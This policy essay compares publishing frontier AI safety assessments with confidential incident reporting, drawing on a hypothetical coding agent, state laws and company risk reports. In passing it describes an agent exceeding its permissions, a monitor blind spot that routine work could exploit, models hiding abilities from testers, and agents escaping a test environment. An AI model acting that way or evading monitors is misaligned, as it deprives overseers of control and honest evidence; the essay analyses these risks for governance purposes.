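A legislature could protect companies without secrecy. Moran's bill would stop plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence, and a similar rule could cover published assessments. The case for abolishing publication would then depend on the narrower point that plaintiffs could use a published assessment to find other evidence. This is a real disadvantage for the company, but an injured customer may have no other way to discover that the developer knew of the weakness. Supporters of the strong form would have to explain why the company's interest should outweigh the customer's. *The California Report* suggests that disclosure combined with outside verification could instead reduce a company's liability by letting it show that it followed good practice.

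### Security and trade secrets

The security argument, one of two about what an assessment contains, is that attackers may learn from a detailed published assessment where safeguards are weak and exploit the weakness before the developer fixes it. An attacker who knew about the blind spot in Larkfield's monitor could make the agent do something harmful early on, then give it routine work until the monitor could no longer see the harmful action.

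Such a disclosure can also endanger companies that had no say in it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites research in which jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards, worked on many models besides the one they were written for. If Larkfield described a successful jailbreak in its system card, it could put its competitors' customers at risk as well as its own.

The report recommends separating general information about risks, which a developer can usually publish safely, from details of a particular vulnerability. The developer should give those details to the companies that can fix the problem before releasing them more widely. The report also rejects "security through obscurity", the hope that a system will stay safe because attackers don't know how it works. Under this approach, Larkfield would publish the eight failures in 400 tasks but withhold the description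 of its monitor, at least until it had repaired the monitor.

Security concerns would justify withholding the whole assessment only if its general conclusions also helped attackers. In a few cases they might. A would-be attacker could learn which model to try from a statement that one model gives much better help with biological weapons than its rivals, even if the statement included no technical detail. A yearly incident total would not reveal this. The security argument probably comes closest to supporting the strong form in such cases, but they involve only a few sentences about a few dangerous capabilities. The argument doesn't obviously apply to the length of Larkfield's test sessions or to who evaluated the model.

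Trade secrets provide a similar argument. An assessment may contain commercially valuable information, such as how a developer trains its safeguards, and submitting it to a regulator in confidence keeps that information from rivals. If the regulator can check the developer's claims as well as the public could, society gets the same protection with less harm to the developer's business. *The California Report* accepts much of this argument. It expects companies to be able to give the government sensitive commercial information "at little risk" if the government stores it securely.

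Under this argument, the regulator should receive the full assessment, but California's law doesn't require this for released models. If Larkfield stopped publishing its system card there, nobody outside the company would receive the information. The EU comes closer to what the argument requires because the AI Office receives the model report.

Even if a regulator reads everything, the argument for confidentiality justifies ending publication only where a developer cannot write an honest summary without revealing a secret. *The California Report* observes that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. Much of a system card may fall into that category. Gailmard and colleagues give an example in which secrecy has a clear drawback. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified in 2023 about the biological risks of advanced AI, but the internal studies behind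 his warning were not public, so nobody outside the company could judge whether he was overstating or understating the danger. Legislators had to decide how much to trust a company with an interest in the answer.

### Comparability and learning from outcomes

Companies design their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Larkfield's agent exceeded its permissions in 2% of its test tasks. Another developer might report 5%, and a reader could not tell whether that agent was worse or its tests were harder. If every company reported incidents to one regulator, under one set of definitions, the figures would be comparable. According to the argument from comparability, the public would learn more from these figures than from companies' system cards.

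Standard categories can help the regulator. *The California Report* predicts that they will make it easier to detect patterns and identify risks that affect many companies at once. But the public sees the figures only after officials have removed the companies' names. A reader could compare agents with chatbots, or this year with last year, but could not compare Larkfield with its rivals. The regulator could publish figures for each company, but that would give up the confidentiality that the argument from candour depends on.

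The figures would also need a measure of exposure, so that incident counts can be divided by the amount of use. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can judge the size of a risk from reports alone without knowing how widely a model is used. A developer with ten incidents may have a safer agent than a developer with two if the first has a hundred times as many customers.

Comparability might justify replacing assessments with totals if totals could overcome both problems and assessments could not be made comparable. But assessments probably could be made comparable, since a regulator could require every developer to run some common tests or to state the length of its test sessions. Outsiders can already compare some aspects of published documents. *The California Report* draws on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers scored 14 developers on how much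 they disclosed. The index measures openness and provides little information about safety, but it put very different companies' disclosures on one scale.

A stronger argument is that tests before release may be poor predictors of how a model behaves in use, so a regulator with limited time should rely on incident reports instead. Gailmard and colleagues add that customers who adapt a model for their own purposes can weaken its safeguards or introduce risks its developer never tested for. They also prefer reports triggered by an event, because these leave the company less discretion than a periodic account of its own risks.

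Drug regulation supports the premises but not the strong conclusion. More than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before they sold a drug. In 1962 it required them to report adverse reactions in addition to testing. Gailmard and colleagues also describe RADAR, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators that found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants after both clinical trials and passive reporting had missed them.

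*The California Report* suggests that a developer could be exempt from mandatory incident reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary of the results. The strong form would do the opposite, exempting the developer from publishing its assessment because it reports incidents.

Whether outcomes can replace assessments depends on the type of danger. Coding agents may fail often enough, and mostly in small enough ways, for developers to learn from the failures before a disaster. If the first failure could kill thousands of people, a regulator cannot wait for outcomes. Even for coding agents, measuring how badly the tests predict behaviour requires both the assessments and the incidents.

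### Cost to smaller firms

The last argument is that public assessments cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. A start-up may have no policy staff or specialist lawyers, and it must pay for the assessment even if its model never causes an incident. A company pays for an incident report only when an incident occurs, which *The California Report* counts as an advantage. Replacing assessments with incident reports would therefore lower the barrier to entry for new developers.

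However, most of the expense may come from the testing itself rather than from publishing the results. *The California Report* points out that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Albergotti reports that Anthropic similarly said, when it supported SB 53, that the bill would formalise processes that it and other developers already followed. In that case, a company would save little by keeping the results private unless it also stopped testing.

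Incident reporting has costs too. Larkfield would need to keep logs and watch for failures all year to report the few that occurred. The government must also pay people to read the reports. *The California Report* cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. That system covers many more companies than a frontier AI law would, so the cost for AI should be much lower.

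Cost would justify the strong form only if publishing a summary were itself a heavy burden and lighter requirements for small firms could not reduce it. California already sets lighter requirements for its lower tier of developers.

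## The case for publishing the assessments

An incident total covers only what has already happened. That may be acceptable for harms that companies can repair and learn from, such as deleted shipping records. The case for publishing safety assessments starts with harms too large to learn from afterward. Its central claim is that only a forecast can warn people of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

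### Why a count can come too late

Suppose there were a 10% chance each year that someone would use an AI model to make and release a biological weapon. The regulator's count of such attacks would still be zero in nine years out of ten. It would almost always be zero if the chance were one in a million, too, so a reader who saw a zero could not tell whether the safeguards were good or the year had been lucky. Testers who posed as attackers before the model's release could at least have reported that it gave them useful help.

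*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains why AI developers may be unable to become safer by studying their accidents, as older industries did. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to do better next time. Models may also improve before adequate safeguards exist, and competition rewards companies that hurry. Finally, a capable model might hide its abilities during tests or get around the restrictions on its use. Hiding abilities would weaken assessments too, because a model that deceives its testers would get a reassuring system card. But testers can look for such deception and record how thoroughly they looked.

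*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes a similar view of evidence in general. It counts prediction, simulation and adversarial testing as proper grounds for policy, alongside observed harms. It also supports incident reporting, because even perfectly designed safety rules would fail to prevent some harms.

Supporters of incident reporting can answer that disasters often have smaller precursors. An agent that escapes from a test environment and does little damage gives some warning of what a worse escape might do. OpenAI described the July attack on Hugging Face as a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A good system for reporting near misses would therefore weaken the argument about time in cases where agents escape control.

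Incident reporting would help less with biological weapons. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pathogen and then gives up is unlikely to tell anyone, and the developer may never learn what the questions were for. Moran's bill would deal with this by making developers report the dangerous capability itself, which is a finding from the assessment.

The argument about time shows that someone outside the company should read the assessment before anything goes wrong. That reader could be a regulator, as in the EU, so supporters of publication need further reasons for the public to read it too. In California, no regulator receives the full assessment of a released model, so any warning in it might never leave the company unless the assessment is published.

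### What outside readers can do

Publishing assessments lets outside readers find mistakes in them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviewed what leading developers had published about their models. Meta had described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", yet the models still refused requests. Some safeguards were probably still active, so the tests may have understated what an attacker could do after removing them. Google had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on, while letting customers retrain two versions of the model on any data they liked, which could easily have removed the safeguards. Newer models have since replaced these, but the reviewers found both problems without special access to either company.

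Experts with private access can find more than readers of a published assessment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He could hardly have found them from a system card. But anyone can read a published assessment without the company's permission, which evaluators need for private access.

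Publication also lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its later conduct. Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company states how much risk it will accept, readers can see if it later weakens that standard. SB 53 gives large developers a legal reason to keep their promises by requiring them to follow the frameworks they publish.

Customers need to know about the particular model they plan to use. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute assessed four leading models but, as Bowen and colleagues note, anonymised the findings it published. Readers could learn what such models were able to do in general, but could not use the findings to choose between them. An annual incident total has the same drawback. Stelling and colleagues add that businesses building products on someone else's model may inherit its operational and legal risks. Other developers also benefit, because it is harder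 for them to dismiss a safeguard as impractical when a rival has already adopted it.

Publishing the assessments would also help the public judge the regulator. Suppose officials had read Larkfield's 90-page assessment and done nothing before the freight company lost its records. The public would want to know whether they had overlooked the two engineers' objection or had read it and disagreed. People could not learn this from an incident total, but they could from the assessment, even if it were published a year or two later, when there would be less risk to security and trade secrets. A customer choosing a model, however, needs the information at release.

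### Three proposals for what to publish

Bowen and colleagues want developers to test a frontier model both with and without its safeguards, and to report both sets of results. The version without safeguards should not refuse any request, and a developer that has no such version would have to make one.

Tests of the unprotected version give an idea of the worst that could happen if an attacker got past the safeguards, retrained the model or stole its weights. Tests of the protected version show what an attacker could do through the ordinary service. They give only a lower bound on the harm, because someone may find a new way past the safeguards after the tests end. Bowen and colleagues therefore draw conclusions from the two results together:

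| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | Risk is probably minimal, even if the developer releases the weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Model often complies | Release may be safe, but later and more capable models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | A restricted service may be safe; the developer must keep the weights secure |
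| Dangerous capability found | Model often complies | The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Where security prevents full publication, the detailed methods and results would go to government bodies. The public would at least learn whether the model had crossed stated thresholds. If a company reported this for both versions, readers could place the model in the table without seeing the dangerous answers.

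Charnock and colleagues propose publishing information about the models that companies use for sensitive work of their own, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. Their definition includes models that the company also sells. They want a public report, in general terms, at least every 90 days and whenever the company's use of these models changes significantly. It would cover capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules. Because companies may resist answering every question, the researchers give priority to four:

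- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and by what methods?

The researchers want companies to publish the assessments because a misaligned model that a company uses internally could manipulate safety research or corrupt its successor's training data, and outsiders usually can't test a model they can't use. They prefer a regular schedule to system cards, which accompany releases, because a company can change how it uses a model without releasing anything.

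More sensitive details would go to regulators or trusted evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could produce the public version cheaply by redacting the quarterly summaries that California and New York require them to submit confidentially.

The researchers acknowledge that publication could do some harm. A company that reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal research might prompt its rivals to speed up. Managers might also examine their own practices less closely if they had to publish what they found. The researchers would handle the most sensitive cases through confidential reports, though this cannot remove a manager's fear that the regulator will object.

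Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* contains the broadest proposal. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, would instead have companies publish a risk report, which sets out the evidence for and against danger and need not reach a verdict. The report should contain all the significant information available for estimating catastrophic risk at the company, now and in the near future. This includes:

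- incidents, such as misaligned behaviour, security failures and mistakes that could increase risk later;
- how well the company kept its own commitments;
- interviews with employees about the risks they see;
- dangers that the available evidence cannot rule out.

A company could redact some of this, mainly intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and outside reviewers would comment on the redactions.

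Redwood's main reason is that a researcher writing a safety case has to argue that the model is safe, and so will tend to look for reasons why it is. The company will also want the case to look good, and Redwood thinks the company would very likely carry on even if nobody could make a good one. At Larkfield, the engineers' objection to overnight use would belong in a risk report, but the author of a safety case would be tempted to leave it out.

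Redwood considers the objection that its proposal is too lenient on developers. When evidence is sparse, a company that only has to report evidence can say that nobody has found compelling signs of danger and continue, whereas one that has to demonstrate safety should stop. Redwood agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but it doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action. It also fears that employees asked for a safety case would search less hard for evidence of risk. As a compromise, it would let the developer include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

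This objection would be strong if a regulator could refuse permission for a release, because a failed safety case would then have consequences. None of the three state laws requires permission before release, so a fuller account of the evidence is probably more useful to the public at present.

Redwood would accept a delay before the full version applied, perhaps until AI could speed up algorithmic progress by around 1.5 times, but it wants companies to run trials much earlier. Charnock and colleagues report one such step, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in 2026 for a risk report covering all four companies.

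### The missing risk tiers

A complaint against OpenAI shows how outsiders can use California's publication duties. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI presented the document as an explanation of how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The company committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers in every category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A model's tier would determine which safeguards it needed.

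The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, examined the models OpenAI had released since then. OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September. In its September analysis, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year by not doing what it had promised in its framework.

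OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices meet particular legal requirements. If so, the system cards might contain much of the promised assessment under different headings.

That is a plausible answer for cyber offence, since OpenAI had rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the older policy, but it doesn't explain the missing tier for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. OpenAI had itself been warning about the danger, and its agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

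The complaint doesn't appear to have led to an official ruling. California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and notes that no court has ruled on the allegations. News reports of the suit don't mention the missing tiers.

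California is using OpenAI's public statements against it. The state Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models closely and test them in secure environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack.

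The lawsuit is also a reason to doubt that a regulator with confidential access will always learn more than the public knows. The attorney general's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively and would continue to share information.

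The Midas Project found the missing tiers using only OpenAI's published documents. It did not have to wait for an incident, and no incident total would have revealed the gap. But it found only that an assessment was missing, not that a model was unsafe, and it could not make OpenAI publish one.

A company can avoid complaints about broken promises by keeping its promises or by making ones that are hard to break. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with a "high" cyber risk, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that these safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently over long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Fortune also reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy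 group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

### Whether the published documents are any good

Critics of publication can object that companies will select flattering evidence, make claims nobody can check and write documents mainly for show. The largest recent set of scores supports much of this objection. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

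They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score an imaginary company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Much of the problem is vague language. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for companies' own planning than for holding them to account.

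The scores need careful interpretation because they measure whether a company wrote a commitment down, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. The reviewers adapted their criteria from earlier work that one of them had led, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Companies have also published new frameworks since the review, including OpenAI's in May 2026. Because a framework describes a company's methods, the scores are weak evidence of the quality of its test results.

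Bowen and colleagues looked at the results themselves, though their review dates from early 2025 and gives no scores. They praised OpenAI's o1 system card, which compared performance with and without safeguards. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version of its models to test for dangerous capabilities, but had not said how often that version refused or how well the safeguards worked. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons tests for Llama 3.1 in only one sentence, reporting that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. DeepSeek's model card for V3 contained no safety evaluation.

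These findings are a good reason to regulate what companies must publish, but a weaker reason to end publication, because the reviewers could identify the weaknesses only by reading the published documents. The peer ceiling also suggests that companies could do much better by adopting practices that at least one competitor already uses. Incident totals are open to similar selective reporting, which outsiders would have more trouble detecting.

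The objection that nobody can check the claims is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can examine its models, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published report leaves a written record that others can use if the truth emerges later. That may be too optimistic, since a company may expect the truth never to emerge, or to emerge only after the model has made a great deal of money.

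Larkfield's card reports that the monitor caught seven of eight violations. A reader can ask how long the sessions lasted but can't confirm either figure. Someone therefore has to test the claims, as METR did when it examined the four companies' internal models. An evaluator with access to Larkfield's model could repeat the 400 tasks and then leave the agent running overnight.

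## The case for different detail for different readers

An evaluator who wants to repeat Larkfield's 400 tasks and then leave the agent running overnight needs the model, the monitor and the original test records. A freight company choosing between agents would want to know how often the agent exceeded its permissions and that no test lasted more than an hour, but it doesn't need a description of how the monitor works. The third position would therefore give the regulator everything, vetted outside reviewers most of it, and the public a redacted assessment along with incident data.

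For Larkfield, the division might look like this:

| Information | Regulator | Vetted reviewers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight failures in 400 tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the test sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the monitor works | Yes | Yes | Only that a monitor exists |
| The two engineers' objection | Yes | Yes | The substance, without their names |
| Training methods | Yes | Only where they affect a risk | No |
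| The deleted shipping records | Full incident report | Full incident report | A short entry with the cause and the damage |

Under this division, customers keep a document they can use to hold Larkfield accountable, and attackers don't get a guide to the monitor. But somebody has to decide which readers see each sentence of a 90-page assessment. If Larkfield decides alone, it could classify the engineers' objection as a trade secret.

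### Sorting the information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three categories of information. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which would have to report if it took part.

The first category covers development and deployment, including the data, computing power and methods behind current and future training runs, and how customers use the models. Only governments would receive it. The second covers risks and harms: safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and reports of incidents and near misses. The third covers mitigations, such as safeguards, monitoring and security standards, including cases where these failed or the company did not adopt them. The second and third categories would go to governments, other developers and independent experts from universities and civil society.

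Larkfield would tell only the government how it trained its model, but would share the eight failures and the workings of its monitor with its competitors. Another developer with the same kind of monitor could then fix its own before losing a customer's data. Kolt and colleagues would limit this sharing to developers that contribute information themselves, so a company could not learn from its rivals' failures while keeping its own private.

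A developer could protect its reputation by removing its name from some of the information it sends to competitors and experts, while the government would know the source. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may still be able to identify the developer from the tests it ran.

The scheme's recipients do not include the public. Governments would get copies of the system cards that developers already publish, but the scheme doesn't require developers to publish anything. The scheme is therefore compatible with the strong form of the claim, in which the public would see only incident totals. A requirement to publish assessments as well would have to come from elsewhere, such as California's law.

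Kolt and colleagues also concede that their categories overlap. A technique for making a model follow instructions is both part of its training, which they would disclose only to governments, and a safeguard, which they would disclose to others too. Their detailed lists don't fully resolve this. In biology, only governments would see an evaluation of how well a model designs experiments, but competitors and experts would also learn whether it can teach someone to make a pandemic pathogen. That division seems to follow commercial sensitivity more than danger. Elsewhere, they suggest that a developer might share evidence of dangerous capabilities with only some government agencies, which would be hard to reconcile with sending it to every participating company.

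Nobody in the scheme is responsible for settling disputes over categories. The developer files the documents, so it would presumably categorize the information first, and it could keep an awkward finding from the experts by classifying it as a training detail. The government could at least notice, because it receives all three categories. This is an advantage over California's rules for released models, but it depends on officials who can understand what they read and have the authority to act. Kolt and colleagues list both as requirements, along with secure storage and independence, and say that governments will need time and talent to develop them.

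Confidential channels don't solve every problem of candour either. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing rigorously. That could happen even if only the regulator read the results, since Larkfield would have nothing to report if it never ran the overnight test. A regulator would have to require certain tests as well as their results.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. For a compulsory scheme, they propose protecting companies from liability that arises from their reports and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also suggest that auditors approved by the regulator could help detect misreporting.

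### Reports from more than one source

A scheme that controls access to incident reports still depends on who submits them. Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call their proposal "hybrid" because it combines three kinds of reporting. Developers would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could also submit reports. A national framework would set minimum requirements for all three.

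In Larkfield's case, the freight company could file its own account of the missing records. The regulator could compare that account with Larkfield's report and ask about anything that appeared in only one. If the freight company also spoke to a journalist, Larkfield would gain little by removing the incident from its public assessment. Reports from the public therefore limit what a developer can hide by redaction, at least for incidents that outsiders notice.

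AI already has open channels of this kind. By September 2023 the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help run, held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, according to Dixon and Frase. It collects press coverage that the public submits, so it can't include a laboratory incident that the press never covered. A confidential channel could supply those incidents. A second public database uses different categories, a problem that Dixon and Frase's standard set of fields would address.

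The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gets safety information about cars from drivers as well as from carmakers. In 2021 it ordered companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems to report crashes. Drivers can also report safety problems through the agency's website, and Dixon and Frase note that the agency uses these complaints to find possible defects and start investigations or recalls.

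Between 2016 and 2021, the agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. From July 2021 to May 2023, it recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automation. Dixon and Frase think the order probably contributed to the increase. The figures suggest that the agency had been missing many crashes, but they don't show how much reporting improved or whether automated cars became more dangerous, because the first counts investigations and the second counts recorded crashes.

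The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, investigates the causes of serious transport accidents. It can use data from sensors and event recorders, so it doesn't have to rely on a company's account. The board publishes safety recommendations but cannot force anyone to follow them, whereas NHTSA can set binding standards. Dixon and Frase want an independent board for AI incidents too, and would explore automatic recorders for AI systems. With such a recorder, an investigator could read the Larkfield agent's whole session, including the part the monitor skipped. Dixon and Frase recognise that companies may resist because the records could reveal trade secrets or create security risks.

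Banking shows why a company may need to tell the public about an incident it has already reported to a regulator. Dixon and Frase describe a rule that gives American banks 36 hours to notify their federal regulator of a cyber incident. The Securities and Exchange Commission separately requires listed companies to disclose security breaches, so a listed bank could have to tell its regulator about a breach in private and its investors in public. The regulator needs to know quickly whether the breach threatens the bank, while investors need enough information to decide whether to hold its shares.

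### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted a voluntary version of the third position. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It must present the evidence, describe the safeguards and how well they work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Each report must also note where the company departed from the practices described in the previous one.

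Anthropic gives the full report to at least 200 employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions, and the public gets a more heavily redacted one. Outside reviewers, when the company uses them, get almost everything. Anthropic would withhold material from them only to comply with legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights.

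The policy's distribution rules don't mention a regulator, the reader who is supposed to get everything. Under the policy alone, the main readers of the full text are the company's own staff and trustees. Laws may require Anthropic to send similar information to governments, and the company says it will handle such requirements in separate documents.

The August 2026 report shows how much a company can publish under these rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had left its biological-weapons filters off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of suspicious traffic.

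Anthropic then used one of its models to search the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other problems like this one were more likely to exist than it had thought. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

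A yearly total might have recorded this as one safeguard failure. The Risk Report explained how the failure happened and which earlier claim it undermined. Zvi (2026), a blogger who had doubted that the reports would be worthwhile, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong. The August report had revealed alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He took a moderately positive view of it "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

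### Who decides what to redact

Anthropic decides what to remove from its public reports. Its policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons, but allows for others. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be very general. In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic gave two reasons for its redactions: the risk of helping people misuse a model, and commercial information whose disclosure would not benefit the public enough. To apply the second reason, the company must weigh its own commercial loss against the public's interest.

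Companies could redact more and more under such rules without breaking them. A company might begin by removing instructions for making a weapon, then remove test results that hint at those instructions, and finally remove the conclusion because readers could infer the results from it. Competition also gives a company reason to treat more information as commercially sensitive over time.

There is little sign yet that this has happened at Anthropic. The August report ran to 186 pages, according to Zvi. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the copy METR reviewed of the automated research section in February's report contained five passages missing from the public version. However, Anthropic removed an entire appendix from the same report, including its title, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of information is missing.

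Counting redactions can also be misleading, because one sentence may matter more than 50 pages. If Larkfield removed only the length of its test sessions, it would have redacted almost nothing but left the public with the wrong impression of its monitor. Larkfield's card would fail Anthropic's better test for a "significantly redacted" report, which is whether someone who read only the public version could still meaningfully judge whether they agreed with the company's conclusions.

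The Next Web describes an example in the August report. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, one of its models, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The review took 24 minutes. The model noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section largely faithful. But it objected that Anthropic had completely removed one of the most informative incidents about whether its models behave as intended, and argued that the company could have published the incident in more abstract terms.

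Anthropic published the objection and described the model's criticisms as fair, but the incident stayed out of the report. The incident may involve something too dangerous to publish even in outline, and a language model's 24-minute review is weak grounds for overruling the people who know the details. Still, the public learned that something important was missing and had no way to find out what it was.

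Readers can see a marked redaction, but they can't see what a company leaves out when it condenses a document, as Larkfield did when it turned 90 pages into three. If the three pages never mention the length of the sessions, readers have no marked gap to question, and the company may not have to justify the omission. Publishing the original text with marked gaps, as Anthropic does, is therefore better than publishing a separate summary, although it gives the company a reason to write the original more cautiously.

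Redaction rules also cannot give readers information the company does not have. The February Risk Report left out the contractor platforms, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic later admitted that it had not considered them a source of risk. Even a regulator with the full report would have read nothing about the missing filters. To discover them, someone had to inspect the systems, or at least ask which ones the company had omitted.

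### Who chooses the reviewers

Outside reviewers are supposed to limit a company's power over redaction. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the redactions, and finds that a report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

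METR was more critical of February's section on automated research, which it said did not adequately support its conclusion. It had read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report as the updated one anticipated. A reviewer who depends on a company for access can therefore still disagree with it in public.

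Anthropic does not have to arrange such reviews for most reports. Its policy requires one only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated to about twice its previous rate, probably because AI is doing the research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, calls this threshold "a very high bar". Anthropic said in August that Claude had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

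The second condition also depends on someone within Anthropic's governance (the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust) considering the report significantly redacted. Employees who have read the full version are well placed to notice a misleading redaction, although they work for the company that made it. They can object, and the policy protects them from retaliation for reporting breaches.

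The Trust can request an outside review even if neither condition applies. Anthropic (2026) added this power in April, along with the power to approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. Zvi wrote that in the Trust's place he would at least request a review of the next one. By then, Anthropic had become less confident about two kinds of risk. It had corrected its February estimate for biological weapons and raised its estimate for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). A fixed rule could require a review whenever a company raises its own estimate of a catastrophic risk, so that nobody inside the company would have to ask for one.

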